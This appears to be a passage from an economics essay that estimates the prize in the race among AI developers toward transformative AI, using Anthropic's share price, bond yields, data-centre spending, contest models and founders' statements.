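On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic's share price rose after the announcement, although giving up a head start should lower it if investors value one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a gain of roughly 7% when the market opened, and *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (AP, 2026) reports a gain of 15.9% by the close.

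Before the announcement, Anthropic's market value was about $1.2 trillion, the same as in the worked example. In Gan's contest, a developer level with two rivals has a 33.3% chance of winning, which drops to 31.1% if it falls six weeks behind. With a prize of $1.8 trillion, that drop reduces its expected winnings by $41 billion, or 3.4% of Anthropic's value. The loss would be smaller if a six-week delay to one stage of training postponed transformative AI by less than six weeks.

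A fall of 3.4% would be hard to detect in a share that moved by several times as much that day, and other news could explain the rise. AI stocks in general were recovering from a sell-off. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose almost 9%, although the Nasdaq index gained only 1.4%. Reuters also reported that day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of the rise to this. The Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) lists further causes: the company's inclusion in a large MSCI share index, which obliged index funds to buy, and several banks' first recommendations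 of the stock, with price targets of up to $135.

Amodei's essay covered more than the delay. According to Nolan, Anthropic is moving over 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Amodei also asked lawmakers for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a limit on recursive self-improvement (using AI models to build more capable successors). Under that limit, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. An investor who thought the essay made such a law more likely could expect rivals to slow down too, leaving Anthropic's odds of winning the race unchanged. 中财网 adds that the safety plans eased some investors' worries about how carefully Anthropic develops its models.

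The day's trading therefore cannot confirm or refute the estimate that six weeks are worth $41 billion, but it is better evidence against extreme views of the race. If the race were winner-take-all and three developers were tied, a six-week delay would have eliminated Anthropic's one-in-three chance of winning, a loss of $600 billion, or half its market value. Index purchases and rumours could hardly have hidden a loss that large. Investors must have thought that the race was not so close, that the delay would not postpone the decisive model, or that arriving slightly later would not mean losing the prize.

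### Interest rates and the chance of transformative AI

Share prices mix expectations about transformative AI with expectations about ordinary software sales. Bond markets offer a way to isolate the first. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, start from the reasons why people save. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. Either belief should make lenders scarce and push up the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. In a standard model the rate is

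*r* = ρ + γ · *g* + *h*,

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* the expected growth of consumption, γ how quickly extra consumption loses its value to someone who already has a lot, and *h* the yearly probability of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%. The paper also compares growth forecasts with real interest rates in many countries and finds that they tend to rise together.

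Actual rates have been far below such levels. In the January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH* (EMH is the hypothesis that market prices reflect all available information), the same three writers put the US 30-year real rate at 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

Low interest rates are stronger evidence against near-certainty of transformative AI than against moderate odds of it. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in ten years and consumption then grows by 30% a year. If investors were sure of this, the formula would put the 30-year real rate at almost 22%. If they gave it a probability of 50%, the rate would be only 5.3%, and at 10% it would be 3.35%, barely above the 3% of a world without transformative AI. This is because a bond's price is an average over possible futures, and an extra dollar is worth almost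 nothing to its owner in the rich future, so the price depends mainly on the future without transformative AI. Low rates are compatible with a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI, and that chance could still account for much of a developer's share price.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term government, inflation-protected and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors lowered either their growth forecasts or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes, whether extinction or an economy of abundance. Studying many releases makes it less likely that unrelated news explains the result, which is a serious risk when studying the single day of Anthropic's delay. But yields respond only to surprises,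 so a release slightly less impressive than investors expected could lower yields even if their confidence in transformative AI remained high.

Both studies use data from before the advances of 2026. By November of that year, high interest rates were among the industry's worries because they make data centres more expensive to finance. Reuters linked the rate increase that traders expected in December to resilient growth and persistent inflation, an explanation that does not require any belief in transformative AI.

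If investors consider transformative AI unlikely, a founder who expects it will value the prize far more highly than they do. In the extreme case where the whole $1.8 trillion depends on transformative AI and investors put its probability at 10%, the prize would be worth $18 trillion if the technology arrives. A founder who puts the probability at 50% would then value the race at $9 trillion today. In practice, part of the prize would exist without transformative AI, so the difference should be smaller.

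### How far to trust the price

Anthropic's share price shows how unstable these estimates are. *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports a low of $73.85 on November 25, when the company was worth less than $1 trillion. At three times base value, the implied prize was about $1.4 trillion. Eight days later it was $2.4 trillion, although nothing in between had obviously made transformative AI worth a trillion dollars more. A bubble would also inflate the implied prize, and it would raise the break-even fine if the founders believed the price.

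Prices are even less reliable when few shares change hands. 快科技 attributes the swings partly to the small number of shares available to trade. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in its IPO, around 7.5% of the total implied by MarketWatch. According to Dina, brokers found almost no one willing to sell in July, and this scarcity pushed up the price without any new revenue to justify it. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is based on an $11 billion investment, less than 1% of that amount, and Pejic doubts that the company could list at close to that price. Buyers in private rounds also often have a right to get their money back before other shareholders, so the price they pay overstates the value of an ordinary share.

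The most optimistic buyers set the price when trading is thin, and opinions about Anthropic vary widely. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quotes a comment that "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits partly explain the volatility. Shareholders also disagreed about the valuation before the listing. Deutscher relays a report that one of them suggested aiming for about $1 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion.

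Insiders may be more optimistic than any of these buyers. The shortage of sellers in July fits this, since the people declining to sell were largely employees and early investors, though some may have been waiting for the IPO. Amodei and his sister Daniela, a co-founder, each sold about $280 million of shares in the IPO, according to 中财网. Their sales are weak evidence against insider optimism, because people with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of it even if they think the shares are cheap.

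The price of a single developer's shares shows what winning the race is worth to that developer, but its largest outside shareholders may prefer that nobody cheats. Alphabet, which owns Google, bought Anthropic shares in the private placement that accompanied the IPO, as did Microsoft and Nvidia. An investor with equal stakes in all three competing developers gains nothing when a violation shifts the prize from one to another, but still bears the added danger.

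Finally, share prices already reflect the rules that investors expect. AP lists tougher restrictions after the Democrats' victories in the November elections among the reasons AI stocks fell that month. Suppose a compute cap would reduce the prize by a fifth, by delaying it or making it more expensive to win, and investors think the cap has a 50% chance of becoming law. If share prices imply a prize of $1.8 trillion, that is the average of $2 trillion without the cap and $1.6 trillion with it. A developer can violate the cap only once it is law, so $1.6 trillion is the right figure for the gain. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how much of a developer's value is prize rather than base value, or with the gap between what investors expect and what a founder may believe.

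## What investment spending implies

Share prices show what outsiders will pay for a developer. Its spending is better evidence of what its leaders believe, since they decide how much to stake. Economists call such evidence revealed preference. Someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket, for example, shows that the concert is worth at least $50 to them. A developer buys only a chance of winning, so if it spends *x* on the race and expects to win with probability *w*, then *w* · Π must be at least *x*, and the prize Π must be worth at least *x*/*w*. A company that stakes $200 billion on a one-in-five chance values winning at $1 trillion or more, unless it is making a mistake or getting something else for the money.

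If *n* equal rivals each spend *x* for a 1/*n* chance of winning, the prize must be worth at least *n* · *x*, their total spending, to justify what each spends.

### Data centres and commitments

On October 14, 2026, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that nine large cloud companies would make $957 billion of capital investments in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* lists the nine as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In May the forecast for 2026 had been $830 billion, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). Other forecasters count different groups of companies:

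| Year | Vanguard | TrendForce (nine companies) | Morgan Stanley (eight companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | | |
| 2025 | $416 billion | about $465 billion | |
| 2026 | $777 billion | $957 billion | |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | over $1.5 trillion | $1.64 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | | $1.76 trillion |

The first column comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* and the last from Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*.

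Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) counted about $800 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's October prospectus. An amended version dated November 10 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion is due within a year and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*.

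OpenAI's plans are harder to determine. In July it raised its forecast of compute spending up to 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion to give its models an edge, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from the same month gives a figure of $856 billion, but Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this may include more kinds of infrastructure. Bernstein analysts added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion, according to 杨 (2026) in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

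Adding these commitments to the cloud companies' spending would count the same chips twice, once in OpenAI's rent and once in the cost of building the data centres. OpenAI has contracts worth about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, and those companies build data centres to fulfil them.

### From total spending to the prize

The economist Gordon Tullock described a contest in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this kind of contest as their leading example of competition between AI companies. A developer that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *X* expects

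Π · *x*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*.

One more dollar raises its expected winnings by Π · *X*/(*x* + *X*)², and it stops spending when that falls to one dollar. If all *n* rivals are alike, *X* is (*n* − 1) · *x*, and the condition becomes

*x* = Π · (*n* − 1)/*n*².

Together they spend Π · (*n* − 1)/*n*. The prize is therefore total spending multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1).

With five rivals, each spends 4/25 of the prize, or 16%, for a 20% chance of winning it, and has an expected profit of 4% of the prize. Together they spend 80%. If the cloud companies' entire $957 billion investment in 2026 went into a race among five rivals, the prize would be worth 1.25 times that amount, or about $1.2 trillion. With three rivals, it would be worth 1.5 times that amount, or about $1.4 trillion.

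In an all-pay auction, by contrast, the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays what they bid. A slightly higher bid can win the whole prize, so competition raises total spending until it equals the prize on average. The same $957 billion in spending would therefore imply a prize of $957 billion. *Search Contests* (2026) finds the same equality when rivals can pay for as many attempts as they like and the best result wins a fixed prize. But the paper mentions AI laboratories as a case in which the prize is not fixed and several companies can profit.

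The two contests differ in how much a lead in spending raises the chance of winning. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) analyses a more general version, in which a rival's chance is proportional to its spending raised to a power τ (tau). Equal rivals then spend τ times as much as in the ordinary Tullock contest, up to the point where their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Five rivals reach that point when τ is 1.25.

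If extra money buys only a small advantage, τ is low and the same spending implies a larger prize. In Gan's contest over arrival dates, doubling research compute multiplies a developer's odds by 1.36, so τ is about 0.44. With five rivals, the prize would then be 2.8 times total spending.

Spending still sets a floor on the value of the prize when a race has many rounds. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) considers two equal rivals who fight a series of battles, much as developers compete with one model after another. Total spending stays below the value of the prize under any rule for choosing the overall winner, provided the contest can end after a finite number of battles. But in a model where costs rise faster than effort, *Success functions in large contests* (2024) finds that spending exceeds the prize once the prize is large enough. That might describe a scramble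 for scarce chips and electricity, although a developer free to leave would not knowingly stay in a contest that cost more than it could expect to win.

### How much of the money is for the race

Cloud companies were building data centres long before there was talk of an AI race. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that about 75% of the largest American cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 goes to AI infrastructure. Vanguard's figures suggest a similar share. Spending above the 2023 level of $154 billion makes up 80% of the 2026 total. The share is 69% if the baseline is assumed to keep growing at about 17% a year, as spending did between 2020 and 2023.

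Much AI infrastructure serves customers who pay for it today, though Anthropic appears to spend more on research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on compute for customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). On those figures, research takes 80% of a $12.1 billion total. But *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts all compute and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion. If that total and the $2.4 billion are both right, the research share is about 73%.

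Parekh notes that Anthropic's compute costs have fallen from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue now covers the research, but customers still use only a small part of the compute.

The share for research must be lower across the industry, because cloud companies also rent computers to firms that train no frontier models. If it is half, the share Gan assumes for a developer in an unrestrained race, the 75% falls to 37.5%. Even this may be too high, since companies would do some research without any rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company's profit rises with its own technology even if its rival makes no progress, and a monopolist would keep developing until the danger outweighed the extra profit.

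*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) gives a payback formula that can serve as a rough check. Each year, AI revenue has to cover wear on the equipment, its running costs and a return on the capital. If $718 billion of equipment (three quarters of $957 billion) lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, it must bring in $144 billion a year to cover wear and $72 billion for the return, a total of $216 billion before electricity and staff. At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of about $108 billion a year, half of that total. The other half depends on other AI products or on future sales, only some of which would come from winning the race.

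The period counted matters as much as the share. Counting only 2026 spending would be right if the race ended at the end of that year. The next table covers three periods, assuming five rivals in an ordinary Tullock contest and discounting later spending at 10% a year. The first two columns use TrendForce's figures, and the third uses Vanguard's, which total $5.4 trillion, or $4.4 trillion after discounting.

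| Share of spending that is for the race | Prize implied by 2026 alone | By 2026 and 2027 | By 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.2 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
| 75% | $0.9 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| 37.5% | $0.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 20% | $0.2 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 10% | $0.1 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $0.6 trillion |

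In an all-pay auction, every figure would be a fifth lower. The figures exclude investment before 2026, which developers can't recover, because a developer deciding whether to continue compares the prize with what it still has to pay. The last column seems the most reasonable, since companies are already signing contracts for the end of the decade. With a race share of 37.5%, it gives a prize of about $2.1 trillion.

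The developers' own plans lead to similar figures. If half of OpenAI's $750 billion is for the race, and that half is 16% of the prize, the prize is $2.3 trillion. Under the same assumptions, Bernstein's figure of $614 billion gives $1.9 trillion, and the $451.6 billion that Anthropic owes before the end of 2030 gives $1.4 trillion. Discounting would reduce each estimate of the prize by about a fifth.

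### Spending before knowing

A company has to order data centres years before it knows how much compute it will need. If it orders too few, it loses customers and falls behind in research, and if it orders too many, some stand idle. Suppose each missing dollar of compute costs the company $3 in lost business, while each idle dollar costs it $1. It should then build enough to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. Heavy spending can therefore be sensible even if its executives expect some capacity to stand idle.

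Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came close to describing such a bet in October 2026, when he said on a podcast that Meta had committed $100 billion or $200 billion to AI infrastructure before anyone could tell him that it would work. *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026) reports that he asked his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, whether he was sure, and Wang answered that it was not clear at all. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, kept warning that failure would be enormously expensive. If Zuckerberg gave the investment an even chance of success, spending $150 billion made sense only if success was worth at least $300 billion to Meta. At a one-in-five chance, it had to be worth at least $750 billion.

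Meta's AI spending can succeed without Meta winning the race, though. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* that Zuckerberg said in July that AI spending was "accelerating every part of our core business" and that Meta would sell some of the technology to other companies. Better advertising raises Meta's base value no matter who builds transformative AI.

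Amodei is more worried about spending too much. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said that a shortage of compute could send customers to competitors, while excessive commitments could leave Anthropic without the revenue to pay for them. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. Under the rule above, planning for the 10th percentile makes sense if a dollar of excess spending does nine times as much harm as a dollar of underspending. That is plausible for a company that could go bankrupt, and less so for Meta or Google, which have other businesses to rely on. Because Anthropic plans this way, its spending understates what it expects to earn.

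OpenAI apparently wants more compute than it can get. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that a person with knowledge of the company's figures told DealBook in September 2026 that it still felt very short of compute. They also cite an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that suppliers can meet only about 70% of demand. If developers would spend more at today's prices but cannot, their actual spending understates how much they value winning the race.

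### Resale, cancellation and mistakes

A contest formula treats all spending as lost, but a rival that loses the race can still rent out or sell its data centres. If every rival could recover 40% of its spending, each dollar spent would cost only 60 cents, and the prize implied by the spending would fall from $2.1 trillion to about $1.2 trillion. Resale may bring in much less if demand for AI disappoints, because many owners will try to sell at once. Dina reports that the International Monetary Fund calls the revenue commitments behind AI deals a "wrong-way risk", because the investment loses value exactly when the promised revenue falls short.

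Some spending commitments are more binding than others. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Such agreements show only that Anthropic values a few months of compute at its price. Bernstein warns that delays and cancellations could reduce OpenAI's spending too. Letters of intent are even less binding. Nvidia's $100 billion letter to OpenAI ended as a $30 billion investment, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

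Part of the money may come from suppliers and investors who bear the loss if a developer fails. Google and Amazon have offered Anthropic up to $35 billion in further conditional financing, and Zinner points out that a supplier's right to payment doesn't guarantee Anthropic will have the money. OpenAI's forecast cash burn is a stricter measure because it leaves out spending that customers and partners pay for. Stan reports that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. If that were its whole stake in a race among five, the prize would be $1.7 trillion. The forecast assumes revenue of $350 billion in 2030, so slower growth would increase the burn.

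The cloud companies are also running down their own cash. The rating agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*.

Some of their spending is defensive. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* argues that a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose corporate customers and partnerships with model developers, and that defensive investment can still destroy value. Whether this spending belongs in the calculation depends on why the customers would leave. If they would go to whoever wins the race, keeping them is part of the value of winning, and a head start would help the company do so. If they would leave only because their supplier had run out of servers, the spending is unrelated to the value of winning.

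Higher component prices distort an estimate of the prize based on spending less than they appear to. TrendForce attributes part of the rise in its forecast to shortages, particularly of memory chips, and to advance payments. In a Tullock contest, doubling the price of compute for everyone leads each rival to buy half as much and spend the same. Higher prices make the prize look larger than it is only while companies are committed to orders they placed earlier.

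Finally, the spending may be a mistake. Tangermann describes Meta as practically absent from the race between the best models despite having committed well over $100 billion, and quotes an analyst who sees it "spending ahead of proven product demand". If Meta's chance of winning is one in twenty, $100 billion spent on the race would imply a prize of $2 trillion, but misjudgment is at least as good an explanation. Such a mistake matters less for deterrence than for investors, because deterrence depends on the founder's own estimate of the prize, even if that estimate is wrong.

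### Agreement with the valuations

Valuations gave a central estimate of about $2 trillion, within a range of $1 trillion to $5 trillion. Spending gives about $2.1 trillion on the middle assumptions, $1.1 trillion if only a fifth of the money is for the race, and $4.7 trillion with Gan's weaker link between compute and winning. The two central estimates are close partly by luck, because assuming a different end date or a different share of spending for the race would easily have moved the spending estimate by a trillion dollars.

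The two estimates are also not independent. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh, and it could raise that much because investors valued it so highly. A fall in share prices would reduce both its valuation and its ability to pay for compute. An error shared by investors and executives would therefore appear in both estimates.

Spending is more useful for judging extreme estimates of the prize. New Constructs' low valuation of Anthropic implied a prize of $216 billion. In a Tullock contest, five rivals would spend a total of $173 billion to win it, but OpenAI alone expects to burn more cash than that by 2030. New Constructs may be right about what Anthropic is worth, but OpenAI is acting as if the prize were larger.

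At the other extreme, a founder might value the race at $9 trillion, as in the earlier example of someone who thinks transformative AI is far more likely than investors do. Five such founders would want to spend $7.2 trillion, more than all the capital spending that Vanguard expects from 2026 to 2030. Nobody is spending on that scale, because the supply of credit, chips and electricity limits spending to far less than these founders would want.

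## What developers say they are competing for, and whether the first takes it

Founders can describe the prize however they like, and their descriptions range from tens of trillions of dollars a year to all the value in the future. These statements are relevant to how large the prize is and to whether the first developer to build transformative AI will keep it, which valuations and spending don't settle.

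### From a $30 trillion market to the value of one company

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably tell investors it had an addressable market of more than $30 trillion. An addressable market is the yearly spending a company says its products could in principle compete for. SpaceX had claimed $28.5 trillion before its own listing. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) compares these figures with the combined 2025 revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 index, which was $2.4 trillion.

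Anthropic reaches such a large number by counting work instead of software. As Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, the estimate covers everything that AI models could do, so it can include what companies now pay lawyers, accountants and engineers. The total is about a quarter of world GDP, or half of what the world pays its workers if wages make up half of GDP.

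Estimating a company's value from the size of its market also requires its market share, its profit margin, and the multiple of yearly profit that investors pay for the company.

value = market × share × margin × multiple

Suppose that by 2036 a developer has 5% of a $30 trillion market. Its revenue is then $1.5 trillion. At a margin of 20% it makes a profit of $300 billion, and at 20 times profit it is worth $6 trillion. Investors who demand 15% a year would pay about $1.5 trillion for that today, if they ignore any profits before 2036. This is close to Anthropic's market value in early December, and to the $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion that investors expected before the listing, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). The match means little, because other assumptions give almost any answer:

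| Assumption changed | Value in 2036 | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Market share of 1% | $1.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| Market share of 20% | $24 trillion | $5.9 trillion |
| Margin of 10% | $3 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| Margin of 40% | $12 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Multiple of 10 | $3 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| Multiple of 30 | $9 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
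| AI does the work for a tenth of the wage | $0.6 trillion | $0.15 trillion |
| Market of $1.5 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $0.07 trillion |

Combining the lowest share, margin and multiple gives $74 billion today, and combining the highest gives almost $18 trillion, 240 times as much.

Anthropic has achieved the low margin. Parekh reports that its adjusted operating margin was 10% in the first half of 2026. The low market share may also be more accurate than 5%. Anthropic reportedly hopes for yearly sales of close to $200 billion by the end of the decade, which is 0.7% of $30 trillion. When Uber went public in 2019, it claimed an addressable market of $6 trillion, which counted every trip by private car and public transport. Five years later its customers spent about $163 billion a year through the app, less than 3% of the $6 trillion, and Uber's own revenue was about $44 billion.

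The choice of market matters more than anything else in the table. The $1.5 trillion in the last row is roughly what businesses outside China spend each year on enterprise software, according to the analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted in Fried (2026), *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Anthropic's $30 trillion figure is based on the wages people earn today, but an employer has no reason to pay a full wage for work that several developers offer to do for a tenth of it. Competition would push the price towards the cost of the compute, though customers would order more work at lower prices, which would make up part of the difference. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Nolan that cheap, industry-specific models built on open-source systems could also take some of Anthropic's share.

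The prize is smaller than the value of the winning company, because a company that lost the race would still have some customers. At a 20% profit margin and a valuation of 20 times profit, each percentage point of a $30 trillion market is worth $1.2 trillion in 2036, or about $300 billion today. The $2 trillion prize implied by valuations therefore corresponds to a company having about 7 percentage points more of the market if it wins than if it loses. If the winner had half the market and the losers had nothing, the prize would be about $15 trillion.

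### The light cone and the profit cap

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once described a prize too large for any such calculation. In an interview reported in TechCrunch's *Sam Altman's leap of faith* (2019), he said OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. It planned to build a generally intelligent system and then ask that system how to earn a return for investors. If this worked, he said, OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and he did not think one group of investors should own that. In physics, the light cone is everything a signal sent from here and now could ever reach.

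OpenAI announced in *OpenAI LP* (2019) that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that any returns beyond that would belong to its non-profit parent. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. The company expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff if it succeeded.

OpenAI's promise to give away everything above a hundredfold return is weaker evidence that its founders expected such returns than it looks, because the promise would cost them nothing if they never reached the cap. OpenAI's decision to drop the cap in 2025 is more informative. In a letter published as *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025), Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". On that account,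 he had stopped expecting a single winner. The change of view was convenient, though, because SoftBank, a large investor, had made part of its funding conditional on a new corporate structure.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimates the benefits of AGI by supposing that it raises everyone on Earth to a standard of living considered respectable in a rich country. World output would rise about tenfold, from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion. Discounted at 5%, the extra $674 trillion a year has a present value of about $13,500 trillion.

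This is the value of AGI to humanity, most of which would go to the people whose lives improved. A fine could hardly deter a founder who treated that value as the prize, since even a 1% chance of $13.5 quadrillion is worth $135 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. But the formula for the break-even fine assumes that a developer values its hundredth trillion as much as its first, and no person does. A share of a quadrillion dollars would add very little to the comfort of a founder who already owns billions. Such a person might still want power over how the future goes, or the satisfaction of having built the technology, and a fine would not take away either.

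### Why the first developer might stay ahead

Anthropic made a winner-take-all argument to investors early on. TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023) quotes a pitch for up to $5 billion, partly to build a model ten times as capable as the best models of the time. Anthropic wrote that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

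The argument depends mainly on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes this as already under way. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes it as saying that Anthropic's models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research". The prospectus also warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus tells investors Anthropic's success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence.

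In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed review of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop" and adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The wording is Mowshowitz's, and the claim is weaker than the one in the 2023 pitch, because a company can believe that it must automate its research to survive without believing that whoever does so first wins everything.

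Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for a future stage at which AI agents could build and train models themselves, but gives no date for it. Today's agents run code and hand over hours of work to other agents. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

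Self-improvement widens the leader's advantage in capability, but it does not by itself lengthen the lead in time, since the follower's research speeds up just as much once its models are as good. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a four-month lead is a little under 5 points. If research ran ten times as fast, as it does at the end of the takeoff period in Gan's model, the same four months would be about 47 points, or more than three years of progress at today's rate.

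Gan's contest does not account for this, because its odds depend only on arrival dates and κ stays the same throughout. Anyone who expects a 47-point gap to decide the market should use a much higher κ for the months after AI takes over research.

Money can lengthen a lead, because a developer with better models earns more, buys more compute and makes faster progress. If progress depends on the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a developer with 20% more compute moves about 10% faster and gains a little over a month on its rival each year. This advantage is real but builds slowly compared with the swings in the market during 2026.

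Customers are another source of advantage, because their payments fund the next model and their use of the current one shows where it fails. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that Anthropic's existing customers were increasing their spending by at least 40% a year.

### Leads that did not last

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three and a half months before Anthropic released its own chatbot, Claude, to the public. OpenAI earned more for about three years. In a December 2025 interview, Amodei said it was perhaps "the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026). It had done so by the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion.

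Parekh compares the change to Pepsi turning into Coke, but adds "for now". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter because users disliked several of its Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% that quarter, after more than doubling in the previous one.

The lead in capability also changed hands. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 169 points, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and scored 174. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate, almost exactly the head start in the reference violation. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's next model had roughly tied Fable 5.2. OpenAI must have been developing that model for months, so Anthropic was never four months ahead, and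 a record among released models is weak evidence of which company is ahead internally.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are also only some months behind the leaders. The gap may be small partly because of distillation, in which a developer queries a rival's model a huge number of times and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, which would mean that competitors paid Anthropic a large sum for help in catching up.

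A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but then it gives up the revenue from selling that model. A developer that secretly breaks the compute cap has to withhold its model anyway, at least for a while, so its head start should be harder to copy than an ordinary one.

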